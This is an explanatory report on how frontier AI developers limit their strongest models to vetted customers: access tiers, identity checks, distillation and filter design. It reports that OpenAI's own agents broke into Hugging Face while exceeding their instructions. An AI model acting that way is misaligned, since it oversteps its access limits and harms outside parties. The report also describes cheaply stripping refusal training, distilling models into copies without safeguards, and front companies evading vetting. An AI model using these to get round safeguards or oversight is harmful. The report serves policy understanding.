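# Restricting the strongest AI models to vetted enterprise and government customers

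## What restricted access is and what it is meant to prevent

Restricted access means offering an AI model, or a less guarded version of it, only to customers whom the developer or a government has approved. It lies between selling a model to anyone who opens an account and keeping it inside the company that built it. Anthropic has released its Claude Mythos models this way since April 2026, and OpenAI runs its own programme for customers who work in cybersecurity. The purpose can be to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them, to keep rivals from copying the model, or both.

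Restricted access concerns frontier models, the most capable models in existence at a given time. A model can drop out of this class within months as better ones appear. Some definitions also include potential danger. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adopted the definition "highly capable foundation models that could exhibit dangerous capabilities". Foundation models are general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. According to Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), a US executive order directed federal agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process and use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Because the process is classified, outsiders cannot check how the agencies decide which models qualify.

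### What the provider keeps and what the customer takes away

A trained language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and software that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. Anyone with the file and powerful enough computers can run the model, alter it and pass it on.

An API (application programming interface) lets customers use a model without possessing it. The customer's software sends a request over the internet, and the provider's servers run the model and return the answer, so the weights never leave the provider. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, compared the arrangement to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

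The customer keeps the model's answers, however, and the provider has no technical control over them once they reach the customer's machine. The customer can store them, publish them or train another model on them. A contract may forbid some of these uses, but the provider sees only the requests and replies, and has to guess what the customer does with the answers.

### The range of release options

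Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The levels mostly reflect how much of a system the developer releases, from use through a website, to use through an API, to the weights, and finally to everything, including the training data. Solaiman treated the choice of customers as a separate decision, which a developer can make for either a hosted model or a download. Restricted access mostly concerns that choice, so it helps to divide API access by which customers are allowed to use it.

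| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the provider can see | What the provider can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Nothing after the download | Nothing; existing copies go on working |
| Open API | Anyone who opens an account | Requests and answers, under whatever name the customer gave | The account, a feature or the whole model |
| Identity-checked API | Customers who prove who they are and, in some schemes, what they want the model for | The same traffic, tied to a known person or organisation | The same, and a banned customer has more trouble coming back |
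| Contract-only access | Organisations that the provider has selected and signed | The traffic, within limits that the contract sets, and the declared purpose | Access, with legal remedies for a breach |
| Internal use only | The provider's own staff | All use on its own systems | All use, unless someone steals the weights |

The largest difference is between the top row and the rest. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can do after release: monitor usage, limit its rate, cut off a customer, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, and withdraw the model. A developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. Safeguards are the refusal training and automatic filters that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, and the refusal training can be removed cheaply. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed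 it from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Limiting who may download a model helps only somewhat, because recipients can pass the file on. Solaiman calls gated downloads unreliable as a technical mechanism, though still a barrier. Solaiman's example is the image model Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked 12 days after its developer first offered it as a hosted service.

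OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that it and Microsoft had found and disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with their operations. A host can do this because the model runs on its servers, which hackers with their own copy of the weights would not need to use. This mechanism is hard to dispute, although OpenAI was defending its own business model and its evidence covers only the groups that the two companies caught.

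How much the provider sees also depends on the contract. Some business customers have had zero data retention, under which the provider does not store their requests and answers. The provider can still filter each request as it arrives, but it cannot search a month of traffic for a pattern that no single request reveals. It may well see less of what a vetted customer does under these terms than of what an unvetted customer does when logs are kept. Anthropic ended the option for its strongest models in June 2026 and now keeps all their traffic for 30 days. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026) noted that the rule extends to customers who already had zero-retention agreements.

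When access to a model is most tightly restricted, the remaining risk is that someone steals its weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, treats securing the weights as a separate defence from restricting access, because a thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards by further training.

Developers also change how widely they release their models. Anthropic released a public version of a Mythos-level model less than three months after deciding that only a handful of organisations could have such a model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). But in November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). A pause on general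 release does not in itself rule out supplying vetted customers.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Suppose a firm wants a small model that repairs faulty database queries. It collects 50,000 faulty queries, sends each one to a strong model through an API, and saves the replies. Then it trains its own model on the pairs of queries and replies, without needing access to the teacher's weights. For each query, the training software measures how far the student's output is from the saved reply and adjusts the student's weights to bring the next output closer. If the pairs are varied enough, the student learns to repair queries outside the collection.

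Most developers do this with their own models to get smaller versions that cost less to run. Adversarial distillation is distillation of a provider's model without permission, usually to build a competitor. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller can obtain and how much computing power it has for training. Distillers especially value reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model produces before its answer, because they show the student how to reach a result as well as the result itself. Companies usually hide the full trace from customers.

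The student model may not inherit the teacher's safeguards. Training on 50,000 repaired queries does not teach a model to refuse a request for malware, and the filters around the teacher are separate programs that stay on the provider's servers.

### Misuse and copying

Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. Their examples include attackers who use a model to find unknown software flaws faster, and an amateur who obtains and deploys a biological agent using a model's step-by-step help. Filters alone handle such cases badly because much of the knowledge is dual-use. A defender and an intruder may ask the same question about the same flaw, and a filter that relies only on the text must either allow both requests or block both. Vetting lets the developer take into account who is asking. *An Example Safety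 Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) gives the example of a developer that might serve a model with dangerous abilities to university virologists while withholding it from others.

Copying is a different kind of problem because no single answer harms the provider, but many answers together do. A rival that distils a model, training its own model on the answers, may ask nothing dangerous, only questions about school mathematics and routine programming.

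That difference in quantity determines which measures work. If a provider caps every account at 1,000 requests a day, an attacker who needs twenty answers about one flaw stays well under the cap, while a rival who wants a million training examples would need 1,000 days or a great many accounts. The cap therefore limits copying but is nearly useless against misuse. Shevlane proposed quotas to limit copying in 2022, under the heading of "model stealing". Some attacks do take more than a few answers. Anthropic describes hacking as a chain of tasks, from reconnaissance to movement through the victim's network, and an attacker who wants help with all of it will run long sessions. But even a long attack uses far fewer answers than a training set does. Hiding the reasoning trace also hinders copying but not misuse, because the rival loses the most valuable training material while the attacker still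 receives the working exploit.

Filters by topic have the opposite weakness, which is that they do very little to prevent copying. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. The public version, Claude Fable 5, hands most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, while a small group of approved organisations gets Claude Mythos 5, with some of those restrictions lifted. The company reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions never trigger the handover, and that in those sessions Fable performs effectively as well as Mythos. This design is sensible against misuse, but a rival who wants ordinary programming answers can buy them from the public version without being on the approved list. Any protection against copying comes from a separate classifier (an AI system that sorts requests) trained to spot distillation attempts. The November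 successors share a model in the same way, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The two aims overlap at one point. A copy without safeguards can be misused, and neither the original provider's filters nor its customer checks apply to it. Shevlane's scheme therefore pairs "use controls", which govern who may do what with a model, with controls on modification and reproduction, which are meant to stop anyone from escaping the use controls by building a version without them. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum both give this reason for treating distillation as a safety matter. The reasoning is sound, but it comes from companies that would lose sales even to a safe copy.

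### Earlier forms of the idea, 2019 to 2025

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs but is weak by present standards. It withheld the full version for fear of automated disinformation, impersonation and spam. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, but the company hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time for discussion. Over the next nine months it published progressively larger versions and shared the largest early with selected partners. When it released the full weights in November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That finding is consistent with a harmless model, a successful delay or unnoticed misuse, and OpenAI said that it could not be aware of all threats. It also acknowledged that language models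 larger than GPT-2 had been available since August.

When OpenAI launched GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights and offered the model through an API in private beta, to which developers had to request access. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API: revenue, the difficulty most organisations would have running such a large model, and the ability to change access later in response to misuse. OpenAI approved customers and uses, and reviewed each application before it went live, asking among other things how open-ended it was and who would use it. OpenAI (2021) said progress with safeguards had allowed it to remove the waiting list after 17 months. Anthropic gave the same reason in 2026 for opening a Mythos-class model to the public.

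In 2022 Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, named the practice "structured access" and set out a theory of it. He defined it as letting people use a model as a tool without giving them the information they would need to recreate it. GPT-2 did not qualify, because OpenAI had held back the larger versions and the smaller ones were worse at everything, including harmless tasks. Shevlane argued that withholding pieces of information can rarely separate good uses from bad. His example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot published without the code that produced its text. Users could do nothing with the model until they found substitute code online, after which they could use it without restriction. Shevlane also responded to the objection that structured access puts power in developers' hands, saying that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access.

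By 2023 the idea of a range of release options was established. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) called the choice between open and closed release a "false dichotomy". In the same year Egan and Heim borrowed know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks use to establish who a client is. They wanted cloud companies to identify clients who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model, and to report high-risk clients to the US government. American export controls covered the sale of advanced chips but left Chinese firms free to rent the same chips remotely. Egan and Heim advised against a blanket ban on such rentals, because a provider can shut off rented computing at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip. Similarly, a developer can cut off access to a model through an API but can't recall a downloaded copy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) later applied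 KYC to the users of a model, proposing that researchers with a legitimate need, such as virologists, should get access to dual-use abilities after verification.

In its 2024 comment, OpenAI suggested giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to models that could strengthen their defences against AI-assisted attacks. It compared delaying wide release to security researchers' practice of keeping a newly found flaw quiet until defenders have had time to fix it. Two years later, Anthropic gave the first Mythos model to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers before anyone else could buy it.

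## How the access programmes of 2026 are built

In 2026 developers restricted their strongest models in three ways. One was to withhold a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April. Another was to sell the same model in two versions, with full safeguards for the public and fewer for vetted customers. The third was to sell customers only the model's finished work, such as a list of flaws in their software with suggested repairs, without giving them access to the model. Anthropic had used all three by the end of August. OpenAI has mostly varied the safeguards, and it also trains separate models that refuse less.

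### Withholding a whole model

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, along with Project Glasswing, the programme through which selected organisations could use it. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, noted that it is a general-purpose model. Anthropic was worried about its ability to find flaws in software and write exploits, the programs that take advantage of such flaws. In a test Willison quotes, Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most advanced public model, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

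According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. They were to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. They used the model through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover their use.

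Withholding a whole model blocks harmless uses along with dangerous ones. A firm that wanted Mythos Preview to write accounting software could not have it, even though nobody feared that use. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had the same defect. Anthropic said it eventually wanted to offer models of this class widely, for cybersecurity and everything else, but first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these on a less risky Opus model. Willison, who was not a partner, said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he thought the risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

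On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, based in more than fifteen countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new members included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware companies, and many were suppliers whose code other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

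Even then, Glasswing had only about 200 members. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, so the programme reached at most about one in a thousand of them. Inadequate safeguards held up a wider release. Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards that were robust enough, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge.

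### One model in two versions

A week later Anthropic put a Mythos-class model on general sale anyway, releasing Claude Fable 5 as the public version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had accepted imprecise filters in order to make them strong, so they redirected many harmless requests to a weaker model along with the dangerous ones. At the launch Anthropic said that it was working to reduce these false positives.

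When the safeguards flag an individual request to Fable 5.2, the current public version, most Claude applications pass it to a model from the less capable Opus line. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. Developers who use the API have to set up this fallback themselves.

Anthropic can therefore move the boundary between public and restricted abilities by adjusting the filters, without withdrawing the model. It did so with the 5.1 versions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that public customers could now use the model to discover vulnerabilities. Partly as a result, users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber filters. Requests to write exploits, scan compiled programs for flaws, or do penetration testing (attacking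 a system with its owner's permission to test its defences) still went to Opus. Anthropic also made the biology filters fire 85% less often on elementary biology and medical questions, but kept them in place for life sciences research and development.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, so comparing their scores shows what the filters take away. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports Fable's result on most tests, and on four it reports a Mythos result alongside Fable's or in place of it.

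| Test | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research tasks) | 74.6% | 75.3% | Not given |
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | Not given | 76.3% | 67.6% |
| CVE Rediscovery (cybersecurity) | Not given | 89.6% | 81.3% |
| Binder design (proteins that attach to a chosen target) | Not given | 85.1% | 82.6% |

Vetted customers gain 0.7 percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Anthropic reported a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model when it ran the same test on the 5.1 generation. The company gives no separate Mythos score for programming, business workflows, computer use or general knowledge work, which suggests that the filters seldom interfere with those tasks.

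The gap was wider on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, where Anthropic reported 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, presumably because more of the tasks resembled hacking and triggered the filters. When that happened, an Opus model finished the task, so Fable could still get credit for it. A customer whose ordinary work resembles security work will therefore notice the restriction more than expected from the science scores.

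Anthropic has published the two cybersecurity scores and the protein-design score for Mythos but not for Fable, so outsiders have no direct measure of how far Fable falls short in the fields where it is restricted. The closest comparison is with Opus 5.5 without safeguards, which trails Mythos by 8 to 9 points on the cybersecurity tests and by 2.5 on protein design. A security team with an unfiltered Opus would have much of what Mythos offers, so having the safeguards lifted probably matters more to a vetted customer than getting the stronger model. Anthropic also lists a 61% score on CyScenarioBench for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's restricted model, but each company's score comes from its own set of tasks, so the figure is weak evidence of which model is better.

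Most of what Anthropic's strongest released model can do is therefore on public sale, at the same price per token as the restricted version. A bank that wants Fable 5.2 to rebuild its software or analyse its portfolios loses almost nothing by not being on the approved list. The restriction affects a narrow group of customers, mainly professional biologists and people who attack systems to test their security. But if the pause on general releases that Anthropic announced in November lasts, the next model may reach vetted customers before any public version exists, as Mythos Preview did.

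### From a hand-picked list to access tiers

At first Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 only through Glasswing. A separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, gave security professionals a single level of reduced safeguards on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October the company merged the two into one programme with three access tiers, all of which include Mythos. An access tier is a level of service defined by who may use it, which model they get and which safeguards apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* defines the tiers as follows.

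| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, imitating a known attacker | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids or transfers between banks | Organisations | 25 |

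Existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access, where Anthropic and the US government review every application together. The bottom tier is far more open than anything Anthropic offered in April. Bug bounty hunters can apply, as can independent researchers with a paid Claude subscription. They get the same model as a power company's red team, but the filters still block their requests for exploit development.

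The tiers also let one company give its employees different levels of access. Anthropic recommends Red Team Access for a firm's penetration testers, Defense Access for the rest of its security team and for developers who do related work, and no special access for everyone else. On most business plans, an administrator must assign access before anyone can use it. Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and the mass destruction of data in every tier.

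The programme adjusts only the cyber safeguards, so a firm with Specialized Access is still subject to the biology filters. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists, which it set up with the US government. Biologists need it because Anthropic has told scientists that Fable will continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development because of their dual-use risks. A drug researcher in this programme gets Mythos with filters designed for professional research, and all other safeguards stay on. The name Mythos therefore covers several products with different restrictions.

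Anthropic now also allows exceptions to its 30-day retention rule. According to Anthropic, eligible members of the cyber programme who already had zero data retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2 until a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, is ready. That system will automatically monitor requests and answers kept in the customer's own storage.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber early in 2026. In April it added tiers in which stricter identity checks unlock more capability, with a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber at the top. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's rollout to about 40 organisations the same month. OpenAI was responding to similar risks, but by making defensive tools more widely available.

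By May the scheme had three levels. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware and checking patches. A smaller group, at first defenders of critical infrastructure, got GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration testing and similar work.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference with a publicly known flaw in React Server Components, a widely used piece of web software. When a user at the standard level asks for a working exploit, a filter blocks the request, or the model declines and offers a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit, a vulnerable server to test it on, and the documentation, but it refuses to run the exploit against a live web address. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber does that,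 so the top level adds the ability to carry out an attack on a system that could belong to someone else, beyond writing one for a test machine.

OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. The pairing resembles Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, but Anthropic describes its two versions as the same model behind different safeguards, while OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber further training.

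In the spring, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 on general sale behind filters while Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview entirely, even though the two models were not very different. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave both a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*, GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two runs out of ten and Mythos in three. With so few runs, the results are practically equal. The most likely explanation for the different choices is that the companies disagreed about how far to trust their filters. By June, Anthropic had moved to a design much like OpenAI's.

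In August OpenAI reorganised the programme under the name Daybreak, with two tiers above the standard service: Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced research. Blue removed the separate filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model. Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to do better at certain attacks.

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one exploit. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, and its predecessor GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%. Removing the filters made almost no difference because Sol's own training led it to refuse. A provider that wants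 to serve penetration testers may therefore have to train another model as well as switch off the filters on the existing one. However, OpenAI chose requests from the riskiest end of security work, so the 2.0% doesn't show how much Blue helps with everyday defence.

The more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, did not always perform better than Sol. It beat Sol on one test of turning known flaws into working exploits, but Sol did best on a harder exploit test with a limit of 300 turns. GPT-5.6-Cyber also scored lower on an evaluation of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI attributed this to the model sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. A vetted customer that needs a thorough code audit might do better with the general-purpose model.

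Vetting customers also doesn't address the risk that an AI agent may exceed its instructions while working for an honest customer. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted that OpenAI was still investigating how its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said GPT-5.6-Cyber had no part in the break-in, but acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It presented the next model in the series, GPT-6 Cyber, partly as an answer to this problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set.

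GPT-6 Cyber came out on 5 November. It belongs to Astra, OpenAI's most capable line of models (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). OpenAI initially limited it to a small number of approved customers because of concern that malicious users could use it to greatly strengthen cyberattacks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). Members of Daybreak Red need a further approval for this model, so the programme in effect has a third tier, above Red. The table shows the rules OpenAI had in place at the end of November.

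| Model | Standard customers | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
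| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

OpenAI has tightened Blue as its models have improved. In August, Blue customers got GPT-5.6 Sol with the cyber filters off. On the GPT-6.2 models, released in November, they face the same safeguards as the general public and need Red to get past them. Individuals cannot apply for Red, so independent researchers now have reduced refusals only on older or weaker models. Anthropic, by contrast, has loosened access by opening its lowest tier, which includes Mythos, to individuals. By the end of 2026, it was no longer clear which company's programme was more restrictive.

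OpenAI takes the same approach in its trusted-access programme for biology research, which asks applicants to show who they are, which institution they belong to, and that their research fits the institution's mission. OpenAI says this helps it tell credible, well-governed life-science users from people without a legitimate scientific need.

In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the leading AI developers as converging on a strategy of selective access. Its examples were Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes, which do not establish that Google, Meta or xAI run anything comparable. Google does take part in Anthropic's programme, Glasswing. It joined as a launch partner, which gave it use of a competitor's restricted model, and approved customers can get Mythos through Google's cloud.

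### Selling only the finished results

In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that most of the danger comes from direct access to a model, because a malicious user can try to steer it towards harmful work. Someone who receives only a security alert or a code patch has much less chance to do so. Anthropic therefore let all customers on its Enterprise plan use Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities.

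The customer picks a collection of code, and Mythos scans it. For each flaw, the tool returns a category, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix. The customer can work on the fix interactively only with the models it already has in Claude Code, and a person has to approve every patch. The customer never writes instructions to Mythos, so it cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. Claude Security has since moved to Mythos 5.2.

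Results-only access can reach far more organisations than vetting can. A hospital with no penetration testers would gain little from Red Team Access, but it can use a list of flaws with fixes attached. This kind of access is less flexible, since the customer gets only what the tool's designers planned for. It also carries some risk, because a description of an unpatched flaw can help attackers as well as the people repairing the software. Anthropic says that Claude Security scans code the customer owns, but its announcement doesn't explain how it checks ownership, and anyone can copy open-source code into a private repository. A customer who wanted to attack that code would still have to write the exploit without Mythos, so the tool would help them less than direct access would.

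Security companies can offer Mythos to their own clients, but Anthropic must approve each offering separately. It sorts the offerings into three types by how directly the client can use the model. In a managed service, the security company's staff operate Mythos and review the work before handing over a report or repaired code. In a constrained product, the client uses software with Mythos inside it but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Any other product is unconstrained, including one that lets clients write their own prompts.

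In October, Anthropic was accepting applications only for managed services. By early December, it was also accepting them for constrained products, but only for defensive work with data retention on. It had still not opened applications for unconstrained products, which would let a security company's clients prompt Mythos directly. The security company would choose those clients, so Anthropic's vetting would no longer determine who used the model.

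OpenAI does not let members of Daybreak pass their access on to clients or build it into products. Companies that want to do so need the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes this programme as a way for approved security firms such as Cloudflare and Cisco to put OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their products and services. Axios reported in August that IBM, Accenture, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could do so as well. An organisation that neither developer has vetted may therefore already depend on a restricted model through a security product it bought from another company.

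## How customers are checked and bound

A firm that wants to use a restricted model directly must pass the developer's checks itself. Suppose a penetration-testing firm with twelve employees applies for Red Team Access, the middle tier of Anthropic's cyber programme. It must show who it is and what work it does, promise to secure its accounts, and accept terms on how it will use the model. Anthropic then monitors the firm's requests for as long as the firm has access.

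These are know-your-customer checks, but they are harder to run on API customers than on the cloud clients Egan and Heim had in mind. Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training* that a client renting enough computing power to train a frontier model is large, easy to identify and committed to a long job, while API customers send huge numbers of small requests, many of them written by software. Developers can't investigate each request, so they examine the account once and leave most of the later checking to automated systems.

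### Identity and company registration

An administrator applies for the whole firm and gives its legal name, address and registration number. According to Anthropic, this person also needs a passport, driving licence or other government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic accepts only the physical document, not photocopies, screenshots or digital IDs, which makes a stolen scan harder to use. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the ID and the selfie.

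OpenAI introduced a similar check for ordinary API customers in April 2025 as a condition for using some of its future models. *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* (Gülen, 2025) reported that one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI has since limited each person to verifying one account or organisation, and further attempts may lead to blocked access (*API Organization Verification*). OpenAI may also compare a company's details with official business or tax records and ask for proof that the applicant has authority to act for it.

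These checks establish that a real person holds the document and that a company of that name exists. They don't show whether the person is acting for someone else or what the company plans to do with the model. They are mainly useful after a provider bans a customer, because the provider then knows whom to turn away if that customer applies again.

Identity checks can also reject honest applicants. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a programmer described finishing the ID and selfie steps, being told they had succeeded, and then finding the status "Identity rejected" with no way to retry. OpenAI's current policy is not to override results manually or give further details about a decision. A solo developer has no colleague who could apply instead, though a single complaint doesn't show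 how common such errors are.

Registering a company is cheap, so Anthropic asks for evidence of real security work before it grants Red Team Access. A testing firm can offer any one of four proofs:

- authority to assign numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams
- a recent credit for a flaw in the catalogue
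- a recognised testing accreditation

A small firm with none of these needs a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

This evidence would be much harder for a front company to fake than a registration number, because the company would have to wait a year or buy an existing firm, and recruit two certified testers. A state intelligence service could manage that. Ansari rated twenty ways of governing models in use, including monitoring and enforcement, and found that commercial technology already supports most of them, but only against users of low to medium capability. The evidence also shows skill and reputation rather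 than honesty, since a certified tester who does authorised work can also break into other people's networks.

Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand currently makes reviews slower. Its target for Defense Access, the lowest tier, is two days, which probably leaves time for automated checks of documents and registers but not for much investigation. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, which helps honest firms with poor paperwork but also lets dishonest ones keep trying.

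### Ownership and sanctions lists

A company's registered address is weak evidence of who controls it. OpenAI lists the countries where it supports its API, and it may suspend customers who use the API or offer it to others outside those countries. A subsidiary in a supported country satisfies this rule whoever its parent company is.

Anthropic's terms excluded China, but Chinese companies went on using its services, for instance through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the ban to any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. For example, an applicant can't buy access if it is wholly owned by a Singapore holding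 company that is 60% owned by a Shanghai company.

TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described the ban as the first public move by a major US AI firm to block customers because of foreign ownership, and said it could affect hundreds of millions in revenue. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) made the broader claim that it was the first limit by any US AI company on sales to China, but Anthropic already had a ban based on location.

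Anthropic argued that the law in places such as China can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. It also feared that these companies would distil its models. Because the rule doesn't require judging a particular firm's intentions, it is simpler to apply than most other checks, but it also excludes Chinese-owned firms with harmless plans.

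Ownership can be hard to trace, however. A shareholder of record may hold the stake for somebody else, and an investor with 40% may control a company through special voting rights. Anthropic's general wording about control covers that investor, but Anthropic has to learn of the voting rights first. Its checklist for cyber applicants asks for a registration number but not a list of owners, so it presumably relies on company registers and commercial databases. Many countries' registers do not name the people who ultimately own a firm. The owners may also change after approval.

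Sellers can check every applicant against sanctions lists, in which governments name people and organisations with whom business is restricted or illegal. OpenAI mentions "compliance or risk screening" as a possible part of business verification, without naming any list. Anthropic's checklist doesn't mention sanctions, although US law obliges both companies to observe them. A match means that a sale may be unlawful. No match means only that no government has listed the name, so the check would miss a newly opened front company.

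### Stated purpose and account security

The testing firm must also describe what its team does and how it will use Claude, and this description limits what it may do. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval e-mail from September, shows how this worked shortly before the company introduced its three tiers. Anthropic lifted its default block on dual-use work such as basic penetration testing, but only for one numbered account and the uses the applicant had described. It continued to block ransomware development, mass data theft, and the servers intruders use to control hacked machines. It could narrow or revoke the approval if the customer went beyond the approved uses.

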